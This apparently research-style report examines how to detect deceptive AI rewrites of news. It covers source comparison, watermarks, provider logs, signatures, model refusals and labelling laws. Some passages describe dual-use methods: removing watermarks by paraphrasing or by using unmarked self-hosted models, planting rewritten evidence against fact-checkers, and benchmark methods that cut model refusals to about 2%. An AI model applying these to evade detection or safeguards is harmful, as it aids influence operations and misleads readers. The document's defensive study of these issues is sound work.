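| OMGuard | Yes | No | The picture, if there is one |
| COVERAGE-TRACE | Yes | No | A chosen fact and any model that gives token probabilities |
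| OmiGraph and Latent Causal Void | No | Yes, articles about the same event | None |
| TRACER | No | Yes, a set of relevant evidence | None |
| Singamsetty and colleagues' detector | No | No | A fact-checker's written reasons |

### When the source is missing, incomplete or wrong

A half-truth detector becomes less accurate when it has to find its own evidence. In *Debating the Unspoken*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model argue for a political claim, a second look for missing context and a third decide. This system judged 84% of claims correctly when it received all the fact-checkers' evidence, but 78% when it had to search a collection of about 42,000 documents. On a sample of 150 claims, its accuracy was 47% with one retrieved passage and 70% with twenty.

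Their search was also easier than searching the open web, because the collection was fixed. A detector looking for the source of a rewrite may find nothing, or may find an article on the same subject that lacks the important fact.

If a paywall limits the checker to the first paragraphs of the source, facts that the rewrite took from the rest will look invented, and the checker can't detect the omission of any fact behind the paywall. If the rewrite is in a different language from its source, the checker must either compare the texts across languages or translate one of them first, and translation can change how certain a claim sounds.

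Support scores can also mislead when a rewrite merges sources. Suppose four of a rewrite's six statements come from one article and two from another. Support is 0.67 against the first article alone, although none of the statements is invented. Checking against both articles together raises support to 1.0, but this can hide recontextualisation. A story that links this week's faulty bolt to the 2011 lorry accident has full support from the two articles combined, so the checker would also need to verify whether either article connects the two events.

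If the source is wrong, a faithful rewrite repeats the mistake and is still rated fully supported, while a rewrite that corrects it is rated less supported. Checking whether the source is true requires other evidence, and models have difficulty determining when to distrust the evidence they receive. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) describes a method for weighing evidence against a model's existing knowledge. With this method, GPT-4o-mini judged 67% of claims correctly when the evidence was correct and 55% when it was not.

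### Rewritten evidence

An attacker can also tamper with the material a checker compares against. Sahar Abdelnabi and Mario Fritz examined such attacks on fact-checking systems in *Fact-Saboteurs* (2023). An attacker can alter relevant evidence so that the system can no longer find or interpret it, or plant new evidence that supports a false claim.

Rewriting models make it easy to plant evidence. An operator could publish the misleading summary of the drug trial on 20 sites, each time in different words. A detector that looks for omissions in related coverage may retrieve several of these copies, and since they all leave out the same patients, it will find nothing missing. Methods that use the actual source are less vulnerable to this, unless the attacker can pass off an altered copy as the original.

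One defence is to count reports with a common origin only once, a rule that Hobbs and Hinson built into their checker. A common origin is hard to recognise when the wording differs and the sites appear unrelated. Hobbs and Hinson's benchmark supplied only one document for each claim, so it didn't test the rule against planted copies.

### What comparison offers in return

Despite these problems, comparing a rewrite with its source tests directly for the harm. It can accept an honest machine translation and flag a distortion that a person typed. Asking for a calmer style or switching models doesn't help the operator evade the check, because the important fact is still missing from the rewrite.

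To get past an accurate comparison, the operator would have to restore the missing fact, which would usually remove the deception. The main exception is that an operator could put the fact in the last paragraph, where few people would read it, and the rewrite would still have full coverage. Comparing the headline and opening separately with the source, as Li and colleagues did with previews, would catch some of these cases.

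Comparing a rewrite with its source can also help an editor repair the text. When OMGuard identified and explained an omission before rewriting the headline, it corrected 75% of the misleading previews. Headline correction succeeded only 17% of the time when the rewriting step received the label "misleading" without an explanation.

Checking a rewrite with 10 statements against a source with 30 facts takes 40 entailment tests, so a platform would have to choose which articles to check. It would often have to search for the source too. *VEX-Bench* (2026) examines how hard machine-written misinformation is to verify.

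A newsroom that uses a rewriting model has the source of every article the model produces, so it can compare the two before publication, even if it knows nothing about how the model was trained. The spun summary "A lazy lion has escaped from a national park in South Africa" scored well on ROUGE, but splitting it into single facts isolates the claim that the lion is lazy, which the source doesn't support.

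## Watermarks, provider records and signed originals

Anyone examining a suspect article usually has only the text to work with, but model providers and news publishers can make this easier by preparing in advance. A provider can build a statistical pattern, called a watermark, into its model's word choices, or keep a copy of everything the model writes. A publisher can digitally sign its articles so that readers can recognise an unaltered copy.

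### How a green-list watermark works

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed the best-known scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model picks each token, a program:

1. feeds a secret key and the token or tokens just before it into a random number generator;
2. uses the result to put a fixed share of all tokens, such as half, on a "green list";
3. adds a constant to the score of every green token;
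4. turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token as usual.

The same key and preceding tokens always produce the same green list, so anyone with the key can reconstruct it later.

In the earlier example, "So long and thanks for" has four possible next words. If "the" and "that" are green and the constant is 1, the probability of "the" rises from 0.33 to 0.52 and the probability of "that" rises from 0.08 to 0.13. The chance of a green token therefore rises from 0.41 to 0.65. Readers don't notice the change because all four words fit.

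The constant has little effect where only one word fits. A token with a probability of 0.99 that is not on the green list keeps a probability of at least 0.97. This weakens the watermark in rewritten news, where the model has little choice over names, figures and quotations. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) makes a similar point about factual passages. It adds that if someone asks Claude only to correct grammar and punctuation, there may be too few corrections for the watermark to be detected.

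To check a text, the detector counts the green tokens and compares the total with what chance would produce. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the formula as

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

where T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones and γ is the share of all tokens on the green list. Suppose the green list contains half of all tokens, and 130 of a text's 200 tokens are green. Chance would produce about 100, so z is 30/√50, or 4.2. Fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score that high.

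If someone rewords half of the text, the new words are green only about half the time. The expected green count falls to 115 and z to 2.1, a score that about one in 50 unmarked texts would reach. The actual drop is somewhat larger because changing a word also changes the green list for the next one. A 50-token extract with the same share of green tokens as the original would also have a z-score of 2.1.

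### Where watermarks are in use

Google and Anthropic both use versions of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind developed. To choose each token, it draws several candidates from the model's ordinary probabilities and puts them through a knockout tournament. With three secret keys, for example, there are eight candidates and three rounds. In each round, each candidate gets a 0 or a 1, calculated from one key, the preceding tokens and the candidate itself. A 1 beats a 0, and the program breaks ties at random. The detector recalculates these numbers for the finished text. Their average is 0.5 without a watermark and higher with one, according to *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026).

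Google DeepMind (2024) announced the watermark for the Gemini app and website in May 2024. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reports that the company believed this was the first large-scale use of a watermark for generated text. Developers using Gemini's API have had trouble finding out whether the text it returns is watermarked. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking*, one reply said it was not, and a later reply corrected this.

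Anthropic began watermarking text from new Claude models in August 2026, when EU rules on marking AI output took effect, and has since extended this to older models. In early December, its page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks. For six of the older ones, the watermark may be unreliable if a user changes the temperature or similar settings. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that OpenAI built a text watermark but said in 2024 that it had not released it, partly out of concern that even a low false positive rate would produce many false accusations at OpenAI's scale.

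Few people can check for these watermarks. Google has no public tool for checking text from its hosted models. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for fact-checkers, news organisations, regulators and some others.

Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open models. With a false positive rate of 1%, their detector found the watermark in 39% of 200-token passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token ones. Since 400 tokens is about 300 words, the detector would miss more than 40% of news articles of that length. The deployed systems may do better or worse, since their settings are secret and the researchers used a simple detector.

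Desyatirikov tested from the outside whether Claude's output has a watermark. A published test found nothing in ten initial attempts on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. A redesigned test found a suspicious pattern in the model's word choices, but the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov set in advance, because the model refused 44% of the requests and refused some kinds more than others.

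Better evidence came after Anthropic started watermarking another model, Claude Sonnet 5. Prompts that had revealed almost no pattern in its output in September revealed one much like Fable's in November. But Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic also lists as watermarked, still showed no clear pattern. The test checks a model for watermarking by giving it thousands of specially designed prompts, so a fact-checker can't use it to find out whether a particular article has the watermark.

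### Removing a watermark by rewording

The best-known test of rewording comes from Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. They trained a paraphrasing model, DIPPER, on pairs of English translations of the same novels, then used it to reword 300-token passages that GPT-2 had written with a green-list watermark.

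| Rewording by DIPPER | Passages with a detectable watermark |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| About 20% of the words | 97.1% |
| About 40% of the words | 85.8% |
| About 60% of the words | 68.9% |
| About 60% of the words, with the content reordered | 57.2% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, the watermark withstood rewording much better than DetectGPT, whose detection rate fell from 70.3% to 4.6% under the heaviest rewording. Nemecek and colleagues conclude from earlier research that the watermark does not survive translation.

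An operator who wants to remove a watermark needs a second model that doesn't add one. If Claude translates an article, the translation has Claude's watermark, because Claude chose every word. But an operator with an unmarked model could use it for the original rewrite and have no watermark to remove. CopyCop's self-hosted models are an example. The watermark on a self-hosted model is added by the code that picks the tokens, and the user can delete that code.

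Developers can instead train a pattern into the model, so that it remains when the user changes the code. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, reviews several such methods. They generally need longer texts for reliable detection than ordinary watermarks do, and a user with powerful hardware can remove the pattern by training the model further.

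No watermark is likely to stop a determined operator. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) state in *Watermarking* that a strong watermark is impossible against someone who adapts their removal method to it. The theory assumes that this person can produce rewrites and judge their quality, and anyone with a good rewriting model can generally do both. Ordinary users are also interested in removing watermarks. Within a week of Anthropic's announcement, a tool that supposedly removed Claude's watermark had more than ten thousand bookmarks on GitHub, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

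### Honest marked texts and false edits

A watermark shows that a model was probably involved, but not what the model did. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press release could carry a watermark even if the press office used Claude only to tidy or translate a human draft.

A watermark that survives editing can also make a false statement look like the model's own. Suppose a model writes a long, accurate report that includes "Inspectors found no cracks in the bridge", and someone deletes "no". The rest of the text is unchanged, so the detector still finds the watermark and the provider appears responsible for the error. Puccetti describes a trade-off between marks that survive editing, which are open to this abuse, and marks that nobody can forge, which are easy to remove.

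### Detecting edits to a watermarked text

*Detecting Post-generation Edits to Watermarked LLM Outputs via Combinatorial Watermarking* (Xie, Siddeek and colleagues, 2025) presents a watermark that can reveal edits made after the text was generated. In its simplest form, it divides all tokens into two sets, A and B. The model favours A for the first token, B for the second, A for the third and so on. An edit often leaves two tokens from the same set next to each other, and the detector flags those places.

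To test the method on misinformation, the researchers generated 139 watermarked texts of 100 tokens each. They then told Gemini 2.5 Flash to change at most six words in each text so that it contained clear misinformation. People checked 50 of the altered texts and agreed that 90% contained clear misinformation.

| Tokens changed | Number of texts | Edits detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 81.4% |
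| 2 | 44 | 90.9% |
| 3 to 9 | 36 | 91.7% |

This is a good result for such small changes, which are the hardest for style-based classifiers to detect. But the detector's thresholds allowed false alarms at about 10% of the unedited positions in a text, so an editor would often see flags in an article that nobody had altered.

The simple pattern also misses some edits. Replacing a token with another from the same set leaves the pattern intact, so some of the successes with one-token changes may have been insertions, deletions or false alarms that fell near the edit. Deleting two, four or six tokens in a row, which could be enough to remove a short qualification, leaves the A and B tokens alternating as before. A longer pattern with four sets detected these deletions much better, though it lowered the quality of the text more. No pattern of this kind would reveal that someone had cut the last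 paragraph, because the remaining text would have no break in it.

Even a perfect version would protect only texts that a model wrote with this watermark. It might suit an agency that publishes machine-written earthquake or sports reports, but reporters write most news articles, and their word choices contain no secret pattern for an edit to disturb. If an operator has another model rewrite a watermarked article completely, the pattern disappears and the detector can't identify the sentence whose meaning changed.

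### Searching a provider's stored outputs

Krishna and colleagues proposed a different defence, in which the provider stores everything its model writes. To check an article, someone submits it and the provider searches for the most similar stored text. If the similarity is above a threshold, the provider reports that its model probably wrote the article. Paraphrasing is less of a problem here because it leaves the content mostly the same.

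The researchers compared searching by meaning with BM25, a standard search method that looks for shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. BM25 worked better. In a collection of 9,000 outputs, it found 95.2% of GPT-2's most heavily paraphrased answers to questions, while the search by meaning found 75.4%. Paraphrases probably keep enough names and technical terms for a word search to find them.

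In the largest test, each collection had 15 million stored texts. At a false positive rate of 1%, the search found 97.3% of paraphrases of book-style texts and 80.4% of paraphrases of Wikipedia-style texts. With only a million stored texts, the figures were 98.3% and 90.0%. News may be closer to the Wikipedia case, since many articles cover the same events in similar terms. Fifteen million texts is also small compared with ChatGPT's traffic, which the researchers put at about two billion visits a month in 2023.

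They thought the cost would be manageable. They estimated that storing ChatGPT's output would take about 5 terabytes a month, roughly the capacity of a portable hard disk, and that searching a month's output on a laptop would take 130 seconds. The larger obstacles are these:

- **Length.** The search found fewer than a quarter of paraphrases when it had only 20 tokens to work with. It needed about 50 to work well.
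- **Privacy.** Stored outputs can contain personal information from users' requests, and a search service could leak some of it. Puccetti adds that keeping every output conflicts with the right under EU law to have personal data erased.
- **Coverage.** Each provider can search only its own records, and nobody keeps central records of what self-hosted models write.

Puccetti suggests that a trusted authority could run a single service that passes a text to every participating provider's detector. Nemecek and colleagues found no such service in 2026. Combining detectors would also increase false positives. If ten providers' detectors each had a false positive rate of 1% and their errors were independent, at least one would flag nearly 10% of human-written texts.

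If a reader asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in a newspaper article, the provider then has a near-copy of the article among its outputs, and a later search of those outputs could wrongly identify the newspaper's original as machine-written. Krishna and colleagues discuss a similar problem with famous texts that models have memorised, such as the Gettysburg Address. For news, comparing the dates would often show which version came first.

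A provider that also keeps its users' inputs could compare a rewrite with its source and see whether the user had asked for a slant, because the input contains both the source text and the instruction. No other method based on origin gives such direct evidence of deception, but this one requires storing even more of what users type.

### Signed originals

A publisher can take a different approach and certify its own article. The usual method works as follows:

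1. The publisher's software runs the article through a hash function, which converts it into a short code. Changing even one character produces a different code.
2. The software signs the code with a private key that only the publisher has.
3. A reader's software recalculates the code from the copy and uses the publisher's public key to check the signature.

The signature check fails if someone deletes "no" from "Inspectors found no cracks in the bridge", but it also fails if someone corrects a comma. It doesn't show what changed or whether the change matters.

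The main standard for attaching such signatures is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. It is better established for images than for text. In a study finished in January 2026, Puccetti found that few organisations used it for text. It works best in formats such as PDF, Word and HTML, where the file can hold the signature alongside the article, but copying and pasting the words removes the signature from the copy.

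The standard also has a method for plain text, which hides the signature in invisible characters. Puccetti considers this an early-stage technique, and a simple program can strip the characters out. Anthropic attaches C2PA credentials to files such as PNG and JPEG images to record that Claude made or processed them, but it relies on the watermark for text itself.

Publishers could also put their signed records in a database that web browsers can search, as in AMP, a 2020 proposal that Puccetti describes. If a copy had lost its signature but was otherwise exact, the browser might still match it. A rewrite would not match, because its code would be completely different.

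A valid signature shows who signed a text and that nobody has changed it since. It does not show that the text is true. CopyCop's operators could sign every article on *The Boston Times* with their own key, but they could not sign as a real newspaper without stealing its key. Signatures may therefore be more useful against cloned news sites than against slanted rewrites published under an invented name.

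A missing signature is very weak evidence of deception while most publishers don't sign their articles. Suppose 100 of 10,000 articles are deceptive rewrites, none of which has a signature from a recognised publisher. If 5% of the honest articles have one, 1.05% of the unsigned articles are deceptive, compared with 1% of all articles. If 95% of the honest articles had signatures, the share would rise to about 17%. Even then, most unsigned articles would be honest, and many would be copies that had lost their signatures.

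### How the three methods compare

| Method | Who must cooperate | What survives rewording | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | The model's provider, which must also let others use the detector | Much of the signal after light edits, less after heavy paraphrasing and little or none after translation | Origin only |
| Stored outputs | The provider of whichever model the operator used | Most matches for paraphrases of 50 tokens or more, in the 2023 tests | Origin, and deception if the provider also kept the source and instruction |
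| Signed original | The publisher, and the makers of readers' software | Nothing, since any change breaks the signature | Whether a copy is exact, and deception if someone compares the rewrite with the original |

The misleading summary of the drug trial is a hard case for all three. If 65% of its roughly 20 tokens were green, the z-score would be about 1.3, and roughly one in ten unmarked sentences would score that high. A search of stored outputs would probably fail too if someone had paraphrased the sentence. The honest summary would be about as hard to trace because it is similarly short.

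The signature doesn't flag the summary either, but a signed copy of the original report would still help a fact-checker. It would establish that the publisher had reported that 10 in 200 patients had headaches without the drug, even if altered copies of the report were circulating.

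## Refusals, account controls and labelling laws

The companies that run rewriting models can act before anyone publishes a deceptive rewrite. They can watch for suspicious accounts, train a model to refuse some requests, or withhold a model from the public. China and the European Union also require labels on some machine-written text.

### Why rewriting requests are hard to judge

Suppose someone pastes the story about the bridge inspection into a chatbot and asks for a 20-word version that sounds alarming. An editor might want to see how far a headline could go before it misrepresents the story. A satirist might be making fun of local panic, and a propagandist might want readers to think the bridge is about to collapse. The model gets the same request from all three. The source text is true and public, so the input contains nothing harmful.

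A misleading summary does harm only if someone presents it to readers as a fair account, whereas instructions for making a weapon are dangerous in anyone's hands. The model rarely has information about where the text will appear. Asking the user doesn't help much, since a propagandist can claim to be an editor.

Refusing whenever a request looks suspicious would mostly affect honest users. Suppose a model receives a million rewriting requests, 1,000 of which come from people who want to deceive. If it refuses 80% of those 1,000 requests and 2% of the rest, it refuses 800 deceptive requests and 19,980 honest ones, so 96% of its refusals are mistakes.

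### What the companies' rules allow

OpenAI sets out rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the spec defines how the company wants its models to behave, which doesn't guarantee that they will behave that way.

Under the October 2025 version, models should translate, paraphrase, summarise or correct text that a user supplies, even when it contains some kinds of material the model could not otherwise produce. OpenAI (2025) reasons that transforming the text adds little risk because the user already has it, and that many simpler tools can do the same. The model must not add forbidden material of its own, and OpenAI's other rules still apply. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to this rule in the revisions of December 2025 and August 2026.

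An accurate news article contains nothing forbidden, so it needs no special permission. Translating a text that the user already has may well add little risk, but this reasoning behind the rule doesn't fit deceptive rewrites. Their harm comes from what the model changes, which the user did not have before.

The Model Spec also bans political content designed to manipulate a particular person or demographic group, but it allows persuasive content for a broad audience. A request to slant a news story against a politician would therefore probably be allowed if it didn't specify a target group. CopyCop's instruction to take a conservative stance against Macron's government didn't specify one.

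OpenAI's usage policies, which apply to customers, are stricter about scale. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines banned campaigning as generating or distributing campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. One slanted rewrite may be within the rules even though a thousand would break them, and a model that sees one conversation at a time can't tell how many have been made. The Model Spec describes a similar problem with spam and scams, which depend on what people do with the text afterwards, so OpenAI deals with them mainly outside the model.

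Google and Anthropic also define misuse largely by its purpose. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bans misleading claims about democratic processes or harmful health practices if the user means to deceive. It also bans passing off generated text as purely human work to deceive, but allows exceptions for purposes such as education and art. Anthropic's usage policy bans misinformation and influence operations on behalf of states. However, Anthropic's constitution for Claude does not treat a persuasive essay requested by a user as a lie by the model.

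There is a good case for allowing most rewriting. People need translations, plain-language versions and opinion pieces, and a campaigner who rewrites a report to stress the harms may be honest. If models refused to write slanted text, their developers would have to decide which slants were acceptable. Determined operators could also avoid the refusals by switching to self-hosted models, while other users would still face them.

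However, a model can do work that used to require a skilled writer, and do it thousands of times in many languages. Refusals at least make misuse less convenient. The model also has the source text, which most readers and platforms don't, so it is better placed than they are to detect a distortion.

This suggests a narrower rule, under which a model could write in any tone the user wanted but would warn the user when it left out a fact that would change the reader's conclusion. For the drug trial, it could write the alarming version and point out that this version omits the headaches among patients who didn't take the drug. A propagandist could ignore the warning, but if the provider had kept the conversation, they could no longer plausibly call the omission an accident.

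### Refusals in VEX-Bench

*VEX-Bench*, a benchmark from September 2026, tested whether seven models would refuse to produce misleading articles. For each of 60 topics, the researchers asked every model to invent a misleading article and, as a separate task, to turn an accurate article into a misleading one. The topics came from news coverage between January 2025 and March 2026, with ten each in health, politics, public safety, finance, identity groups and the environment.

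For each task, they used a direct request and six methods from earlier research on generating misinformation and getting around safeguards. This made 5,880 attempts (60 topics × 2 tasks × 7 models × 7 methods).

The models refused 85% of direct requests to rewrite an article and 68% of direct requests to invent one. Across all seven methods, they refused 32% of rewriting requests and 34% of invention requests. The most effective method reduced refusals to 2% for rewriting and less than 1% for invention.

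| Model | Refused direct request: invent | Refused direct request: rewrite | Refused, all methods: invent | Refused, all methods: rewrite | VEX score: invent | VEX score: rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 48% | 43% | 32 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37% | 82% | 37% | 38% | 35 | 40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 80% | 23% | 17% | 45 | 51 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 97% | 95% | 60% | 59% | 24 | 21 |
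| Grok-4.1-Fast | 38% | 93% | 14% | 22% | 62 | 53 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22% | 73% | 9% | 17% | 62 | 54 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 100% | 72% | 50% | 30% | 30 | 42 |

The refusal figures seem to include attempts that produced no usable article. The VEX scores are averages over the seven methods, on a scale from 0 to 100.

GPT-5.4, Grok and DeepSeek refused direct requests to rewrite much more often than direct requests to invent, while Kimi did the opposite. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced far fewer misleading articles about health, politics, public safety and identity groups than about finance and the environment.

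Refusals probably offer less protection in practice than the 85% rate suggests. The benchmark required each rewrite to come with a list of the changes and a statement of its central misleading claim, so it was hard to make a direct request without revealing its purpose. An operator who asks only for a shorter or more critical version reveals much less about the purpose.

A model that complies with a rewriting request doesn't necessarily produce deceptive text. With one method, GPT-5.4 refused only 5% of the rewriting requests, but a fact-checking program found support for every claim in the articles it wrote. The articles may have been harmless, or they may have misled only by omission, which checking individual claims would not reveal.

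### What the VEX score measures

The VEX score combines how often a method works with how demanding the resulting articles look to a fact-checker:

VEX = S × N × D

Here S is the share of attempts that produced a valid article, N is the share that the model did not refuse, and D is the average of five ratings, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1. For direct rewriting requests, S was 0.27, N was 0.15 and D was 0.58, so the score was about 0.024, or 2.4 out of 100.

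If N excludes unusable articles, the formula counts some failures twice. Gemini produced a misleading rewrite for 20% of direct requests, so the formula would multiply its ratings by 0.2 twice, leaving 4% of their value. The score may therefore make models that often refuse look safer than they are.

GPT-5.2 based its ratings on the text alone. The table shows the averages over the seven methods, converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

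| What GPT-5.2 rated | Invented articles | Rewritten articles |
|---|---|---|
| Number of specific, checkable claims | 91 | 91 |
| Harm that could follow if people believed the article | 53 | 51 |
| Signs of a credible source | 68 | 74 |
| Resemblance to real journalism | 65 | 66 |
| Apparent effort needed to check it | 58 | 51 |

Rewrites looked more credible because they kept institutions and attributions from the real article. They also looked somewhat easier to check. Two of the researchers rated 100 of the articles, and GPT-5.2's ratings matched theirs fairly well.

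The score measures how hard a text looks to check, and how urgent and credible it seems. It doesn't measure whether the text deceives readers, because the study included no ordinary readers. A dull rewrite that omits one important fact might score low and still mislead nearly all its readers.

On average, the fact-checking program found support for 63% of the claims in articles rewritten from true source material, compared with 26% in invented articles and about 96% in the accurate originals. With one method, the figure for rewritten articles was 83%. Someone who spot-checked a few claims in such an article could easily find nothing wrong.

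However, many of the rewrites named people, organisations or contacts that don't exist. The average score for real names fell from nearly 100% in the originals to 46% in the rewrites. Looking up the names would expose many of these articles, though a more careful operator could tell the model not to invent names.

### The cost of checking

Writing an article cost 1.45 US cents on average and checking it cost 17.86 cents, about 12 times as much. The ratio ranged from 3.6 for Gemini to 169 for Grok, whose articles cost about 0.13 cents each to write. Ten thousand Grok articles would cost about $13 to write and $2,160 to check.

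Checking cost between 15 and 22 cents for every model, so the ratios differ mostly because of the price of writing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the checking, and web searches made up about two-thirds of the cost. Human fact-checkers would presumably cost much more.

The researchers don't give separate costs for the two tasks. Comparing a rewrite with a known source might be cheaper than checking an invented story, because it doesn't require searching the web for every claim. A platform that has to find the source first would lose part of that saving.

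### What a provider sees that a reader doesn't

A provider can judge an account by its whole history as well as by each request. It can see whether the account gives the same instruction hundreds of times, how quickly it sends requests and which other accounts appear to belong to the same people. It can also compare the source text, the instruction and the output, while a reader sees only the finished article and its byline.

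OpenAI's October 2026 report describes an Iran-based network that used ChatGPT to check and revise articles, then offered them to small and medium-sized online publications under the names of seven invented journalists. The company calls the operation "Bogus Bylines", according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026). One of the invented journalists, Ervin B. Hoskins, had a column in a small Florida newspaper about the consequences of the war with Iran, according to Mina's *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (2026).

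i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026) reports that the operators asked ChatGPT to polish English articles, adapt them to a publication's submission rules and draft messages to editors. Individually, these are requests that any freelance writer working in a second language might make. But these operators wrote their instructions in Persian, hid their locations with VPNs, and produced work for seven authors whom they mostly presented as Americans.

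The articles would have been difficult to identify by their content. Some were nuanced, and one that criticised an Israeli minister also supported Israel's security. More than a dozen websites published or redistributed nearly 100 of them. Middle East Monitor published at least 21, though it later removed those it learned were AI-generated.

The operators in this case seem to have supplied their own opinion articles, some of which may have been accurate, and the clearest deception was about who wrote them. The case therefore differs from a deceptive rewrite of accurate news, but it shows that an account's history can reveal an operation when no single request would.

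The history did not quickly reveal the activity, which began in July 2025, about 15 months before OpenAI's announcement. Iran Journal reported that one of the invented names, Michael Harrison, had already come up in March 2026, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. Companies that share such names with each other can find linked accounts sooner.

OpenAI announced a second case at the same time. A Russian group had used ChatGPT to run a fake Latin American think tank that spread anti-Ukraine propaganda, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Some people working for it did not know they were helping a Russian operation.

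### Earlier reports and their limits

The clearest example of rewriting in OpenAI's reports dates from August 2024. The company described an Iranian operation that had asked its models to rewrite other social media users' comments, according to SC Media's *Iranian influence operation disrupted by OpenAI*. The operation posted through a dozen accounts on X and one on Instagram, some posing as progressives and others as conservatives. It also published longer articles on five fake news sites.

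Rewriting real comments gives an operator text that already sounds like the community it came from. A reader would see only a plausible opinion, but the provider could see the original comment and the request to reword it. The operation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* apparently attracted little attention. The company said it had passed information to government, campaigns and other companies.

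Banning accounts does not stop an operation permanently. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) reports that the same group came back and again wrote its instructions in Persian. The group generated batches of short comments in English and Spanish, and accounts on X posted them while pretending to belong to residents of the countries they discussed. Repeating the same methods made the group efficient, but probably also made it easier to recognise.

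Sometimes the decisive evidence comes from outside the provider. OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) describes five accounts that wrote a small number of articles and tweets. So few texts would hardly stand out, but they appeared on websites and accounts that others had publicly linked to two known Iranian operations.

These reports cover only operations that OpenAI caught and chose to describe. They don't include the number of accounts it wrongly banned or operations it missed, so nobody can calculate a true or false positive rate from them. They also don't systematically compare rewrites with their sources.

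A provider could make that comparison and check whether the omissions favour one side. Suppose 60 of an account's rewrites omit an important qualification. If each omission were equally likely to favour either side, the chance of 55 or more favouring the same side would be less than one in a billion. The provider would still have to rule out a slant in the sources or in its own model.

The main objection to routinely comparing every input with its output is privacy. A newspaper may give a model unpublished reporting, and the provider would then be analysing confidential work. The provider could limit the comparison to accounts that looked suspicious for other reasons, but it would then miss operators who behaved like ordinary publishers.

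### Staged release and open-weight models

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group first and widens access as it learns how people misuse the model. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, releasing larger versions over nine months, partly because it feared people would use the model to write misleading news. A delay gives researchers time to study misuse and build detectors.

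Anyone can download and self-host an open-weight model, so its developer can't withdraw it later. In August 2025, OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which it says it designed for teams that want to run and customise models on their own equipment.

Withholding the newest models would probably do little to prevent deceptive rewriting, which doesn't require a very capable model. CopyCop appears to have done it with Llama 3, which many people already have on their computers.

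Open models also let newsrooms rewrite confidential material without sending it to an outside company, and let researchers examine a model for hidden slants. These benefits are a reason not to restrict open models unless doing so would prevent substantial harm.

Rewriting is therefore a weak reason to restrict models, but a future model might make it a stronger one. A system that could find thousands of suitable articles, choose the most damaging true facts and tailor each version to its readers would add more than fluent wording. A staged release would then let the developer test for those abilities before making the weights public.

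### Labelling rules in the European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers and for those who publish the output. Providers must mark generated or manipulated text so that software can detect its origin, for example with a watermark. They are exempt to the extent that the system only helps with standard editing, or doesn't substantially change the user's input or its meaning.

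Under the second duty, organisations and professionals must disclose that they used AI to generate or manipulate text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for publishing it.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to give providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. For large companies, the higher of the two is the maximum.

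A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply. Its first draft, from December 2025, asked providers to combine several kinds of mark because no single technique is reliable enough. It also asked publishers relying on the editorial exemption to keep records of the review and of who was responsible.

The Act does not exempt open-source systems from Article 50, and it applies to operators outside the EU if people in the EU use the output. It would be difficult to enforce against an anonymous Russian website with a self-hosted model.

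### Labelling rules in China

China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require visible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content. For text, the label can go at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in between. Providers must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata, including the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content.

Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it, and social media platforms must check posts for the hidden label. If a platform finds the label, it must tell readers that the content is AI-generated. If it finds no label, it marks the post as possibly AI-generated when the user has declared it, and as suspected AI-generated when it finds other signs of AI.

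A provider may supply text without a visible label if the user asks. It must first explain the user's duty to label the text, and then keep records, including who received the text, for at least six months. The measures do not expressly exempt standard editing or text under editorial responsibility. Copying the text out of its file leaves the hidden label behind, as with signed articles.

### Three rewrites under these rules

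The bridge and drug-trial examples show how the rules treat different kinds of distortion. The table covers the case in which an AI system made each rewrite and someone published it as news.

| Rewrite | Must the provider mark it in the EU? | Must the publisher disclose AI use in the EU? | Does it need a label in China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the tone: repairs "will drag on for" three weeks | Unclear, since this may count as standard editing | Yes, unless the editorial exemption applies | Generally yes |
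| Drops a fact: the summary omits headaches among patients not given the drug | Probably, if the model summarised the article, but less clear if it only deleted a sentence | Yes, unless the editorial exemption applies | Generally yes |
| Reverses a fact: inspectors "found cracks" | Probably, because the meaning has changed | Yes, unless the editorial exemption applies | Generally yes |

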